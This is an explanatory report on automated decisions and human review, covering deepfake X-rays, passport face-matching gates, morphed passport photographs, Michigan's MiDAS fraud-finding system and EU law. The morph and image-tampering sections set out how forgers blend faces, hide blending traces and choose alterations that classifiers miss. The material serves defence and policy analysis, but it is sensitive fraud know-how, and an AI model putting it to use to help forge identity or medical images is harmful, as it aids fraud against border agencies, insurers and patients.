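People no longer need specialist software to produce a false X-ray. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries, led by Mickael Tordjman. The radiologists first assessed 154 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. Only seven of the 17 noticed that some looked artificial. Once they knew some were generated, they told real from generated images with 75% accuracy, and their years of experience made no difference.

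JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated images, so they usually reported the disease that a generated image was supposed to show.

In other studies, radiologists had mixed results. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) reports that radiologists working individually recognised 74% of synthetic X-rays, and that by voting together they classified 96.7% of all the X-rays correctly. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study of 182 radiologists in which recognition was 91% for X-rays but only 70% for CT scans.

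The results were much worse with newer image generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real X-rays and 1,280 generated ones. The radiologists recognised 45% of the generated images, and 34% of those that were made from a real, normal X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real images fake.

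That false alarm rate would make visual checks impractical where fakes are rare. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake and radiologists performed as they did in this study, they would flag about 76 real X-rays per 1,000 and have a one in three chance of recognising the fake. In practice, they would probably flag fewer X-rays, both real and fake, because 80% of the images in the study were fake.

### When the ranking reverses

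Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of unaltered images and doctors misread 10%. The classifier makes fewer errors if nobody tampers with the images, but doctors could make fewer if enough images are altered. If A is the classifier's advantage on unaltered images, here five percentage points, and B is the doctors' advantage on altered ones, the two make equally many errors when the share of altered images is A / (A + B).

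Suppose the classifier is always wrong on images with changes too faint to see, and doctors are wrong on 10% of them, as on unaltered images. B is then 90 points, and the break-even share is 5 / 95, or about one image in 19. The error rates for convincing false findings come from the counts in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment, on the assumption that the software would have done equally badly on the second set of scans.

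| Alteration | Classifier wrong | Doctors wrong | Share at which doctors become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too faint to see | 100% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Convincing, doctors not warned | 93% | 94% | Never |
| Convincing, doctors warned | 93% | 73% | 20% |

If the software was wrong about every altered scan, as stated in the paper's summary, the second figure becomes 47% and the third, the break-even share, becomes 16%. The break-even share would be higher than estimated if warned doctors make more mistakes on genuine images. For example, if the warning raised their error rate on those images from 10% to 15%, the share would be 33% instead of 20%.

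The break-even share for faint changes is much more sensitive to the classifier's original advantage. If the classifier were only one point better than doctors on unaltered images, one altered image in 91 would cancel that advantage. The calculation also weights all errors equally. If an error on an altered image did ten times the harm of an ordinary one, the break-even share would fall from 5.3% to about 0.6%.

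Tampering with one in 19 of a whole country's medical images seems unlikely. But a dishonest doctor could easily alter one in five of their own, so an insurer should apply the calculation to each clinic as well as to the total. The rate of tampering while doctors check every image is also a poor guide to the rate once review ends, because a faint alteration has little chance of working under review and few people will bother to make one.

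### Securing the image and checking for fraud

The most direct defence is to make alterations detectable by having the scanner attach a digital signature to each image. Any later change makes the signature invalid. Signatures protect against both faint and convincing changes, whether or not a doctor reviews the image. Mirsky and colleagues call them the best way to detect tampering. The standard file format for medical images already allowed signatures in 2019, but they had not seen a hospital system that used them. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not even encrypt images on their internal networks, because encryption there was not common practice. Tordjman's group and Wang and colleagues were still recommending signatures in 2026.

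Signatures cannot reveal interference with the camera before it takes the picture, and they do not help an insurer that accepts unsigned copies from claimants. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, or having an independent organisation process the images so that neither doctors nor insurers can change them. They also warn that hospitals replace their computer systems very slowly.

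Detection software is useful where signatures are missing. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. But a forger can look for an alteration the detector misses, so its accuracy on known fakes has the same weakness as a classifier's accuracy on ordinary cases. Performance can also depend on which software made the fake. According to Tordjman (2026), two OpenAI models recognised ChatGPT's X-rays with 85% and 83% accuracy, while models from Meta and Google reached 59% and 56%.

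Random human checks work better against repeated fraud than against a single attack. Suppose an insurer has doctors re-read 5% of the images its classifier has approved, and they catch 90% of the errors caused by faint alterations. Each altered image then has a 4.5% chance of being caught. Someone who submits 50 has about a 90% chance of being caught at least once, but someone who alters one patient's scan to hide a cancer will probably get away with it. Random re-reading at a single screening site could also take years to reveal a doubled miss rate.

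These checks do little against borderline cases or convincing fakes if the doctor re-reads the same altered file. The doctor should see the original from the hospital's archive or, better still, a computer should compare the two files, which it can do for every image without using any of a radiologist's time.

Radiologists in a clinic have some protection that the experiments mostly removed. Zhou and colleagues note that radiologists can consult a patient's history and earlier images, which may expose a wholly substituted picture. A false cancer will also usually lead to more tests, and a biopsy may show that it isn't there. A hidden cancer leads to no further tests, and radiologists were worst at recognising this kind of alteration after a warning.

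A screening programme that stops reviewing normal results would therefore lose a good defence against faint changes to images, but only a weak one against convincing removal of signs of disease. Since few people have a reason to tamper with screening images, signatures and secure networks may be enough to make up for the loss. An insurer that pays claims based on a classifier's output faces a greater risk because the people who supply the images profit from the classifier's mistakes, much like a passport applicant who submits a photograph blended from two faces.

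## Passport checks: matching faces, look-alikes and blended photographs

At many airports, a machine decides whether a traveller is the person in the passport. The traveller puts the passport on a reader, a camera photographs the traveller's face, and software scores how similar the picture is to the one stored in the passport's chip. If the score reaches the cut-off, the gate opens. Otherwise an officer takes over.

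Automated passport gates are a form of selective automation, because most travellers pass without an officer comparing their face with the photograph. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* notes that staff supervise the gates and can override them. However, someone watching a row of gates is not examining each match.

The software can make a false match, which lets an impostor through the gate, or a false non-match, which turns away the passport's rightful owner. A false non-match usually delays the owner by only a few minutes, because an officer then checks the passport, but after a false match nobody looks at the photograph again.

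Modern passports are hard to alter, so an impostor does better with a genuine one. He or she can use the passport of someone who looks similar, or apply for a passport with a photograph blended from two faces. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* describes impostors with genuine passports as a key enabler of organised crime at the UK border, but nobody knows how many such impostors there are.

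### How well passport officers match faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 staff of the Sydney Passport Office, who averaged more than eight years in the job. In the most realistic test, 34 students went from desk to desk on a normal working day. Thirty officers each had ten seconds to judge whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student in front of them. They rejected 6% of the correct photographs and accepted 14% of the wrong ones.

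The test was easier than real passport work in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and each wrong photograph was only the closest likeness among about 17 students of the same sex. About half the photographs were wrong, whereas impostors at a border are rare. If officers behave like the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancers were rare, they would accept a larger share of impostors at work. But the test was also harder in some ways, because the pictures were small and the officers could not ask questions or spend longer on a doubtful face.

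Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs of the same people with older ones. Together they recognised only 71% of the matching pairs and rejected 89% of the mismatched ones. The officers took much longer than the students but were no more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2% and the general population 81.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

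Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that experience does not help because officers rarely find out whether they were right. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, yet their scores ranged from perfect to below 70% on tasks where guessing would score 50%. The passport office could therefore gain more by choosing staff for their ability than by giving them this training.

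Other research supports selecting people for their ability to recognise faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, scored 97% on a difficult test. Forensic examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations, scored 90%, and students scored 82%.

### One examiner combined with an algorithm

Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared forensic examiners, students and four algorithms on 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for examiners and 0.68 for students. The algorithms, built between 2015 and 2017, ranged from 0.68 for the oldest to 0.96 for the newest. Combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave a median area of 1.0, a perfect score, which was better than combining two examiners' ratings.

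Twenty pairs are too few to show that the combination never fails, and the examiners could spend far longer on each pair than an officer can at a border. Forensic examiners are also unusually good at expressing doubt. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", whereas super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end. A rating that separates "probably" from "certainly" provides more information to combine with a software score.

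An airport gate does not combine judgments in this way, because officers check only the travellers it rejects.

Officers also do badly when software leaves them the hardest comparisons. Passport offices search their databases for people applying under a second name, and the software returns a list of the most similar faces for a person to check. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained people made errors on more than half of these lists. Passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day did no better. On a similar test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers scored 76%, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. A second reviewer, which the EU's AI Act will require for some biometric identifications, helps less if the same faces confuse both reviewers.

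### Repeated tests on photographs the makers have not seen

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the closest thing to a model accuracy audit among the cases so far. Companies submit their face-matching software free of charge, and NIST tests it on photographs it keeps private. Grother (2025), in *NIST’s Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, describes the tests as independent, regular, repeatable and public. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an update in March 2026, two months after the previous one, brought the total to more than 350 algorithms.

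By contrast, a hospital comparing the skin-lesion software DERM with a rival product has no public ranking like NIST's, and no independent body automatically retests DERM when its maker changes it.

Keeping the photographs secret stops companies from training their software on them, but a company could still gradually adapt its software to the test by submitting many versions. New images reduce that risk. Biometric Update reported that NIST paused its tests in August 2025 partly to introduce new sets of images.

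The results are far better than the officers' scores. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that the best system as of 30 March 2026 failed to match two police photographs of the same person about once in 500 attempts, with the cut-off set to allow one false match in a million. Error rates in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years over several decades, so the algorithms that Phillips and colleagues tested are long out of date.

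Some products are less accurate. On photographs taken at borders, the algorithm ranked 112th in March 2026 missed 1.1% of true pairs at the same false match rate. Companies choose whether to take part, and may submit a prototype that differs from the version used at an airport. NIST also does not test the airport's own camera and lighting, so the operator must test them.

### Poor images, old photographs and twins

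Image quality greatly affects the miss rate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a leading system's miss rate rises about eighteenfold, to roughly 1 in 30, when it matches kiosk pictures to visa photographs. A gate with that miss rate would send about 33,000 of every million honest travellers to an officer, compared with 2,000 at a miss rate of 1 in 500. These unnecessary referrals are expensive but fairly safe.

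Faces also change while a passport is valid. NIST reports separate results for photographs taken at least 12 years apart and for faces turned well away from the camera. In March 2026, a new algorithm from the company ROC ranked fourth on ordinary police photographs but fourteenth on the turned faces. An airport should therefore choose software based on the test that most closely matches the airport's own conditions.

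Twins cause the opposite error. Identical twins make up less than 1% of the population, and a test that pairs people at random will almost never pair someone with their twin. We therefore can't infer from a false match rate of one in a million whether a gate would accept a woman travelling on her twin sister's passport. NIST tests twins separately, as in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022). The weakness remains, and NIST still calls it "the twins problem".

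### Whose passports are easiest for someone else to use

NIST also reports errors by age, sex and region of birth. For false matches, its *FRTE Demographics* compares people of the same sex, age group and region, which is appropriate because an impostor would choose the passport of someone similar in these respects. The cut-off gives an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

At that cut-off, the best-performing system in March 2025 had a false match rate of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists also calculated average differences for the top ten systems:

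| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

These ratios are uncertain because the narrowest groups contain fewer people and because wrong names on some countries' photographs can make correct matches look false. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice.

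An impostor who can choose among several passports has a better chance than these rates suggest. If each passport has probability f of a false match, the chance that at least one of n passports works is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 16 passports, roughly as many as White and colleagues had to choose from when they picked their wrong photographs, that chance is about 0.1% at the rate for the Eastern European men and about 28% at the rate for the older West African women. The second figure is twice the 14% of wrong photographs that the Sydney officers accepted.

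The officers faced a different group of people, and the calculation assumes that the impostor can tell which passport will score highest. A stricter cut-off would also lower the 28%. For most travellers the software is clearly better than an officer at rejecting look-alikes, but an airport cannot infer from the overall rate that this is true for every group.

Human officers may not correct these differences, because people also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. At a gate, a high false match rate for a group makes its members' lost and stolen passports more useful to impostors, but it does not stop those members from travelling.

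False non-matches vary less between groups than false matches do, and depend more on the photograph. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody has adjusted for very tall or short people, can cause them. Better photography would reduce these errors, but false match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent.

In a police search, the same kind of false match can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search their national database. It ran 3,914 searches for people who had no photograph among the about 180,000 reference images, and 3,513 for people who did.

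| Group | Searches returning a wrong person, lower cut-off (0.8) | People correctly found, higher cut-off (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The figure for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). At the higher cut-off, the software returned no wrong people, but it found only 91.9% of those in the database, compared with nearly everyone with no cut-off.

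Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A good audit can reveal unequal errors, but it doesn't determine which cut-off is used.

### A photograph that belongs to two people

A morph is a photograph blended from two or more faces. Suppose a man wanted by the border authorities has a friend of similar age and appearance. They blend their photographs, and the friend uses the result to apply for a passport in his own name. If the passport office accepts the photograph, it issues a genuine passport that both men can use.

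Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that anyone can make a morph with a phone app or desktop software. The blending may leave odd-looking skin or faint traces around the eyes and nostrils, but the applicant can touch these up or hide them by printing and scanning the picture. Digital signatures, which protect medical scans well, do not help here because the applicant alters the photograph before the passport office puts it in the passport.

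In 2018 activists in Germany got a composite photograph into a passport, and Slovenia has reported cases too. Ngan and Grother say the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work. Nobody knows how many others have gone undetected.

### Why a cut-off that works for honest travellers fails

Agencies set the cut-off using pairs of photographs of the same person and pairs of different people. A morph does not fit either group, because it contains part of the traveller's own face. Suppose a matcher gives these scores out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

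| Pair | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 70 to 100 |
| Photographs of two different people | 0 to 30 |
| A morph and either person blended into it | 45 to 75 |

A cut-off of 40 would accept every honest traveller and reject every ordinary impostor, so it would look perfect in an ordinary test, but it would also accept every morph. Raising the cut-off to 76 would stop the morphs but turn away honest travellers who score between 70 and 75, many of whom have old or poor photographs.

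Better matching software has not solved the problem of blended photographs, or morphs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026), five leading developers' miss rates have fallen markedly over seven years, but their software's resistance to morphs has improved little, if at all. This may be because software that tolerates changes in a person's face also tolerates the changes that blending introduces. Early results from Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna suggest that matchers are becoming more resistant, though morphs are improving too, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

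### Who notices a morph

In experiments by Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), people who were not expecting morphs accepted evenly blended ones as true matches 68% of the time. After the researchers told them about morphs and trained them briefly, the figure fell to 21%. But these morphs were fairly crude. When Kramer and colleagues (2019) used better ones, people made many errors, training did not help, and a simple computer model did better than they did.

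Knowing what to look for, such as a scar or mole missing from the photograph or a difference in ear shape, can still help an examiner who has enough time. The Norwegian ID Centre trains government staff to examine suspected morphs. Franco's workshop also included a proposal to put super-recognisers at the front of the border queue, but people who are good at matching ordinary photographs may not be good at spotting morphs.

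Some detection software examines a single photograph for traces of blending. It can work well on types of morph it was trained on, but Ngan and Grother report that its accuracy on unfamiliar types is "often very poor". A fraudster can therefore defeat it with a new morphing program. Other software compares the suspected morph with a trusted photograph, such as one from the gate's camera. Its accuracy varies less across types of morph because it relies more on differences between the two faces than on traces left by a particular program.

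One of the best detectors of the second kind catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. If a million travellers used a country's gates and 100 of them carried morphs, the detector would catch 72 morphs, miss 28 and flag about 10,000 honest travellers. Officers would have to examine about 140 flagged people for each morph caught.

If the gates already rejected 1 in 500 honest travellers, the detector would increase these rejections about sixfold. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport might compensate by making its face matcher less strict, but acknowledge that this could let more ordinary impostors through. Ngan has proposed running detectors in the background first and having staff investigate the flagged photographs later. That would show how common morphs are without delaying passengers.

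The 72% figure also depends on which morphs NIST includes. NIST keeps introducing new types and recently added two made with diffusion models, a kind of image generator. This makes the test much more useful against fraud than a fixed set of images would be, though a fraudster may still have a method that NIST has not tried.

### An officer at the gate or a camera at the passport office

Bringing back officers to compare every face would do little against morphs, because the photograph does resemble the traveller. It would probably also let in more ordinary look-alikes than good software does. Officers are more useful after something raises suspicion. They can question the traveller, take a better photograph, and check fingerprints against those stored in some countries' passports. Passport offices usually collect fingerprints in person, so an applicant has much less chance to manipulate them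 than a photograph.

The better protection against morphs is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. Under live enrolment, trained staff take the photograph in person and send it directly to the passport office. The applicant then cannot blend it with another face, and nobody has to recognise a morph afterwards. Ngan and Grother call keeping morphs out of the system "one of the most effective defenses". Some applicants would have to travel, although town halls and post offices could take the photographs. An unattended photo booth is less secure, because someone could hold up a tablet showing a morph.

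Live enrolment does not stop a thief from using a look-alike's passport at the border, or from trying to renew it in person. For renewals, the passport office can compare the new photograph with the holder's earlier ones and search its database for the same face under other names. White and colleagues' results suggest that the office should choose staff to check these matches by testing how well they match faces.

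A country that introduced live enrolment today would still have older passports in use for up to ten years. Its gates would also accept passports from countries that let applicants submit their own photos. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with secure enrolment. Officers could then spend their time on passports that might contain a morph.

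## Michigan's benefit fraud system: an audit after the reviewers were removed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could find a claimant guilty of fraud, set a penalty and start collecting it without any employee looking at the case. The people it accused often got no human review. By contrast, when an airport gate rejects a traveller, an officer usually checks the passport within minutes. Screening programmes that drop review usually do so for reassuring results, and a doctor still sees the patients whom the software flags.

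The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency learned how often these fraud accusations were wrong only by re-examining them after it had stopped making the findings automatically. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, one reason for automating was that CSG Government Solutions, a contractor on the project, wanted to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance may have been a fault or good judgment, and the agency needed evidence to tell which.

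### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. The court describes how MiDAS arrived at such a finding:

1. The software compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not say in which weeks a person had earned the money, MiDAS spread it evenly over all 13. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and properly claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would record $500 of wages in every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing.
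2. MiDAS sent her a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. If she had chosen to go paperless, the questionnaire went to her online account, and a generic email told her to look there without mentioning fraud. The software looked back six years, so many people had long since stopped claiming.
3. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. Answering could also lead to a fraud finding. If she ticked "I needed the money", the software found fraud even if she had denied any intent.
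4. MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, with interest of 1% a month.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit, did not answer her questionnaire. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty, then overturned the fraud finding in 2017. Someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. A missing answer proves neither fraud nor that the person had no chance to see the question.

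### Written rules, not a trained model

MiDAS applied if-then rules written by people, called logic trees, and did not learn from past cases. An agency still needs the same evidence before removing review as it would for a trained classifier: how often the findings are wrong, whether staff would do better, and who suffers from the errors.

Written rules do make some faults easier to spot in advance. Anyone who read Michigan's rules could see that the system treated silence as guilt and that the software could not establish intent. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

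However, no one could tell from reading the rules how many honest people they would catch, because that depended on how many employers failed to report weekly wages and how many former claimants still read their messages. To find out, the agency would have had to investigate a sample of real cases.

### What the later reviews found

The best-known figure is that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. It comes from an interim review in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer alone had decided these cases. The agency's final results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are lower:

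| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, interim review | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement, interim review | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Computer alone, final review | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| Referred to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |

The state's own figure for findings made wholly by computer is therefore 85%, not 93%. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining cases.

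A reversal does not always mean that the person was honest. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that was based on a missing answer, so the case of someone who cheated and ignored the questionnaire also counts as an error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the interim reversals in staff-involved cases to averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, and the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do.

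The reversal rates therefore measure the share of findings that lacked adequate proof. That is still the relevant error, because the agency needed proof of intent before it could impose a fraud penalty. The reviews covered only people the agency had already found guilty, so they give no estimate of how much fraud MiDAS missed.

### Did the investigators help?

The drop from 85% to 44% could reflect human review or a difference in the cases investigators received. Suppose they received 1,000 flagged cases, of which 850 were false alarms, as in the other group. If they cleared 732 of the 850 and confirmed all 150 genuine cases, they would have made 268 fraud findings, of which 118 (44%) were wrong. If the agency had instead sent them stronger cases, with only 440 false alarms in 1,000, and they had found fraud in every one, 44% of the findings would also have been wrong. Review prevented 732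 false accusations in the first scenario and none in the second. The agency's figures cannot distinguish the two because they omit the people investigators cleared.

The automatic cases and the staff-involved cases probably did differ. A federal monitoring report found that most of the automatic intent findings it examined rested on an unreturned questionnaire. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-involved cases as including contact with the claimant, and a claimant's answer would give the investigator more evidence.

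It is also unclear which cases belonged in which group. The agency counted about 28,000 staff-involved cases in May 2017 but 22,589 in August. It estimated that only about 14.8% of all findings might fit the definition of automatic decisions used by one set of plaintiffs. Hyon Pak's file shows why the cases were hard to classify. An employee typed in Pak's old answers and opened the cases, and about four hours later an automatic process closed them as fraud. One employee testified that she saw no sign of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

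The agency could have measured what human review added by randomly assigning flagged cases to an investigator or to the software alone, withholding all penalties, and then fully investigating both groups.

Even without such a test, an error rate of 44% shows that involving staff did not make the findings reliable. Employees could decide cases using the same logic trees and the same averaged wages as the software. A reviewer who applies the same rules to the same data will repeat the software's mistakes, much as an ophthalmologist looking at the same retinal photographs repeated most of IDx-DR's errors. Asking the employer for weekly wages would have given reviewers new information.

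### Why the errors went on for nearly two years

The agency had no reference standard for its fraud findings, although a model for one existed. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B* describes a programme in which every state investigates random samples of three types of benefit denial, with at least 150 cases of each type a year. Staff contact the claimant and the employer instead of relying on the file.

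A much smaller sample would have revealed MiDAS's high error rate. If 85% of findings are wrong, 20 randomly chosen ones will include about 17 errors, and almost certainly at least 12. One investigator could have found a problem this large within weeks, whereas a mammography site might need years to notice that its miss rate had doubled.

The penalties made MiDAS look successful. The state intended the system partly to raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). WDET's *Levin* reports federal figures of nearly 30,000 people flagged and $57 million in penalties in 2014 and 2015. Such totals also rise when the software accuses more innocent people.

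Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, testified that she was unaware of any "issues" and that MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". Geskey and the head of the modernisation project had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud and concluded that it did not, but the final review found that treating overpayments as fraud was the most common error.

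In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, an agency spokesman said "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information. But the system routinely handled incomplete wage records, so any fair test would have included them.

### Why counting appeals can mislead

One visible warning sign was the backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). But only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases, or 7%, ended in a decision on appeal. The agency also withdrew 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge, so more people may have appealed, but probably no more than one in five.

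Suppose two systems each accuse 1,000 people, judges always decide correctly, and only the wrongly accused appeal:

| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong findings | 850 | 100 |
| Wrongly accused people who appeal | 8% | 68% |
| Successful appeals | 68 | 68 |
| Findings overturned on appeal | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Findings actually wrong | 85% | 10% |

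An agency that counted only overturned findings as errors would estimate a 6.8% error rate for both systems, which is less than a twelfth of the first system's actual rate. The success rate of appeals is 100% in both columns, so it doesn't distinguish the systems either. When agency staff rechecked 7,328 of the cases pulled back from judges, they upheld fraud in only 8%, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). That was close to the final figure for the computer's findings, but a fairly accurate system could produce the same result if innocent people were much more likely to appeal.

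Many people learned of the accusation only after the 30 days to appeal had passed. Teddy Broe, whose case the Michigan Supreme Court describes in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), had stopped using his online account when his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as late, then decided in his favour. Grant Bauserman appealed in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, three months before it accepted that he had done nothing wrong.

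### The lawsuits and what changed

Claimants sued state officials in April 2015. That August, after staff warned Moffet-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often, the agency turned off the automatic findings. A Labor Department official told her in September that fraud determinations "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November, the Labor Department formally found that Michigan had violated federal law.

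The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) sets out the settlement terms, under which the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In February 2019 the state was still looking for roughly 500 people it owed refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

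A refund does not compensate someone for losses suffered while the state held the money. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in 2022 that people could seek damages under the state constitution. The claimants received a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the Ford School.

Cahoo and three others did less well in a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune, without deciding whether the notices were constitutional. The court reasoned that the four plaintiffs had lost no current benefits, and that the state had sent notices and offered several levels of appeal before taking any money. But an appeal leaves the accused person to find and correct the error, work that falls to the agency when it reviews a case before deciding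 it.

Since August 2015, trained staff have decided all of Michigan's fraud cases. Department of Labor guidance also forbids finding fraud before both the claimant and the employer have had a chance to be heard.

MiDAS remained in use. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that the software could stop payments when the agency received conflicting information. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a state audit that counted about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, with no payments made on nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but an honest claimant is harmed as soon as payments stop, even if only a person can make the final finding. WEMU (2024) reported that the agency was working with the consultancy Deloitte on a replacement for MiDAS.

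Recent federal audits have focused on catching more fraud. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) examines how well the department oversees states' efforts to find people who claimed benefits in several states at once. The inspector general had identified $29 billion in payments to such claimants and shared the data and the method for finding them. Each state must still decide whether a flagged claim was fraudulent. Before penalising anyone over a flagged claim, a state could fully investigate a few dozen chosen at random, which would be enough to reveal an error rate near Michigan's.

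## European law: a person must be able to overrule the system

An unemployment agency in the European Union could not simply issue fraud findings automatically, as Michigan did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's AI Act also requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them and override their output. Neither law exempts software that makes fewer errors than people do.

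### When software may decide alone

Article 22 has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

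That human intervention can come on appeal, so no one has to examine the case before the decision takes effect. A bank that qualifies for the contract exception may let software refuse a loan, as long as a member of staff reviews the case if the applicant objects.

The GDPR's introductory notes mention fraud monitoring as something a national law may authorise, so an automated fraud system could be lawful. It would need safeguards, including suitable statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Michigan's practice of spreading wages evenly over 13 weeks would probably not have counted as a suitable method.

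The rules are stricter for health data and for biometric data that identify a person, and a contract is not enough to permit fully automated decisions based on them. It is debatable whether a normal mammogram result counts as a decision that significantly affects the woman. If it does, a programme that lets software issue the result alone needs either her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

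### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

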